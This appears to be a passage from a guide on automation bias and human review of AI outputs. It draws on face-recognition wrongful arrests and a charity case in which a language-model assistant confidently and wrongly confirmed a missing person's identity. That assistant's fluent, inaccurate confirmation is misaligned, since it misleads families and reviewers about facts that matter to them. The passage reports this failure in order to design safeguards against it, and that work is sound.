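Many experiments may exaggerate automation bias because they test people who have no reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of it. But expertise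 does not remove the risk. A trained examiner in Michigan picked Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates as the suspect in a watch theft, and Detroit police wrongly arrested him.

#### Checking what a language model wrote

A person who reviews a language model's reply sees confident prose instead of a label. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office and study tasks in which fluent help from a model gave people a strong sense of understanding while they learned the least. A caseworker could similarly read a clear paragraph about Daniel, feel well informed and not notice that the date of birth is missing.

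*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a test that would reveal this. Participants estimate the probability of each possible answer, discuss the question with a language model and then estimate again. The researchers know which answer the model favours, so they can measure how far people move towards it when it is right and when it is wrong. Useful reviewers should move further when the model is right. If the charity's caseworkers moved equally far in both cases, their agreement with the assistant would not be evidence that a reply was correct.

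### Designing a review that adds evidence

*Trusting the Tool* summarises experiments showing that people over-rely on a machine less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations are less dependable because they can make people rely on the machine more, and they help mainly when checking its answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can easily check an explanation that quotes the relevant line of R-2207, but not a paragraph of reasoning about why the patient is probably Daniel.

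A review of the sister's enquiry could run as follows:

1. The caseworker sees the sister's description and the original entry, without the assistant's reply or the validator's score.
2. The caseworker chooses "same person", "different person" or "cannot tell", and names the detail that decides it.
3. The software then reveals the assistant's reply. It keeps the first answer in the log, even if the caseworker changes it.
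4. "Same person" does not release a confirmation. It prompts a call to the ward, with an open question about the patient's name and date of birth.

Step 2 would have stopped the false confirmation, because no detail in R-2207 establishes that the patient is Daniel.

If a search returns several candidates, the software should shuffle them. The Washington Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to falsely match prints at the top of a computer's list.

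The charity should also test its reviewers. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* gave mock examiners three candidate faces and randomly assigned each a high, medium or low confidence score. The charity could attach random scores to practice cases in the same way. Because the scores are random, any preference for high-scoring candidates must come from seeing the score. The charity could also add known false confirmations to the practice queue and count how many each reviewer misses.

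Hurried reviews need particular attention because time pressure increases reliance on automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A caseworker with 40 messages waiting may skip the first judgement unless the software requires it, so the charity should also test the process when caseworkers are this busy.

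### Verification by two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires two people to verify identifications made by high-risk remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing features such as faces with a reference database. The requirement does not cover systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. It also does not cover the charity's comparison of names and birth dates.

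Where the rule applies, an organisation may not act or decide on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could therefore exempt the police, even though verification is most important when an identification can lead to an arrest.

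The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The second person may know the first one's answer and still count as checking "separately". According to the Act's introductory text, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and a log of both verifications could be enough. If two officers compare the same blurry image with the same candidate, the resemblance could mislead them both. In the Lipps case, two careful comparisons of the fake ID with her picture would not have shown who carried the ID into the bank. The charity should have one caseworker examine the record and another phone the hospital, so that the second check brings in new evidence.

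### Holding irreversible actions

The charity should list the actions it could not easily undo, such as ending a search, telling the wider family or closing a file. The software should refuse to carry them out until a caseworker has logged independent confirmation, meaning evidence from somewhere other than the record that produced the lead. In Richardson's case, an employer's time cards would have met this standard, but the second lineup identification did not.

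After the Williams case, Detroit adopted a similar rule that its officers would not arrest anyone solely because of a match or the photo lineup that follows it (ACLU California Action, 2024). Unlike the earlier warning, this rule specifically prohibits arrests based only on the lineup, which is a weak second check.

A hold causes delay, so the charity should still allow actions that can be reversed. While the hospital checks its patient, the software can mark Daniel's file "possible lead" and send somebody to the ward, and the searchers can keep looking. The charity should also make one person responsible for the hold and set a time for the next call. Otherwise, a true match could wait for days because each caseworker assumes another has phoned.

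### Logs, corrections and notice

To trace an error, staff need to know the search's input as well as its output. The EU AI Act requires systems covered by the two-person rule to log when the search ran, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Fargo's detectives would have learned from such a log that West Fargo had searched with the photograph on the ID. The charity should also keep every rejected draft, the validator's result for each, the caseworker's first judgement and the name of whoever released the reply.

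A correction has to reach everyone who received the false claim. The sister may have told her parents, the charity may have told the searchers, and a partner organisation may have copied Daniel's status into its own database. A caseworker should phone the sister, because a written message reversing the good news may go unread. The caseworker should say plainly that the earlier reply was wrong, explain what the register shows and tell her that the search has resumed. Each organisation that received the status should confirm that it has corrected its copy.

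Dropping a claim does not correct it. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that prosecutors dismissed the charges against Lipps, but her lawyer said there had been "no formal retraction of the cloud of suspicion". She had asked for a specific statement that she was not involved. Even a court order may not remove every copy of a claim. Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that a judge in another Jacksonville case ordered the authorities to expunge a wrongly accused man's record, but a police report remained.

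People also can't challenge a match they don't know about. The Post's records from more than 1,000 investigations showed that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that police had used face recognition, according to Biometric Update. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified". If the police had told Richardson about the match and asked where he was that day, he could have offered his time cards before they sought a warrant.

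The charity's mistake affects the patient at St Anne's as well as the Osei family. If he is David, strangers now know where he is being treated and may try to visit him. The charity should tell the hospital what it disclosed, so that staff can warn him and turn visitors away. It should also check whether David's own relatives are looking for him, because they would not have found him in a register that listed him as Daniel.
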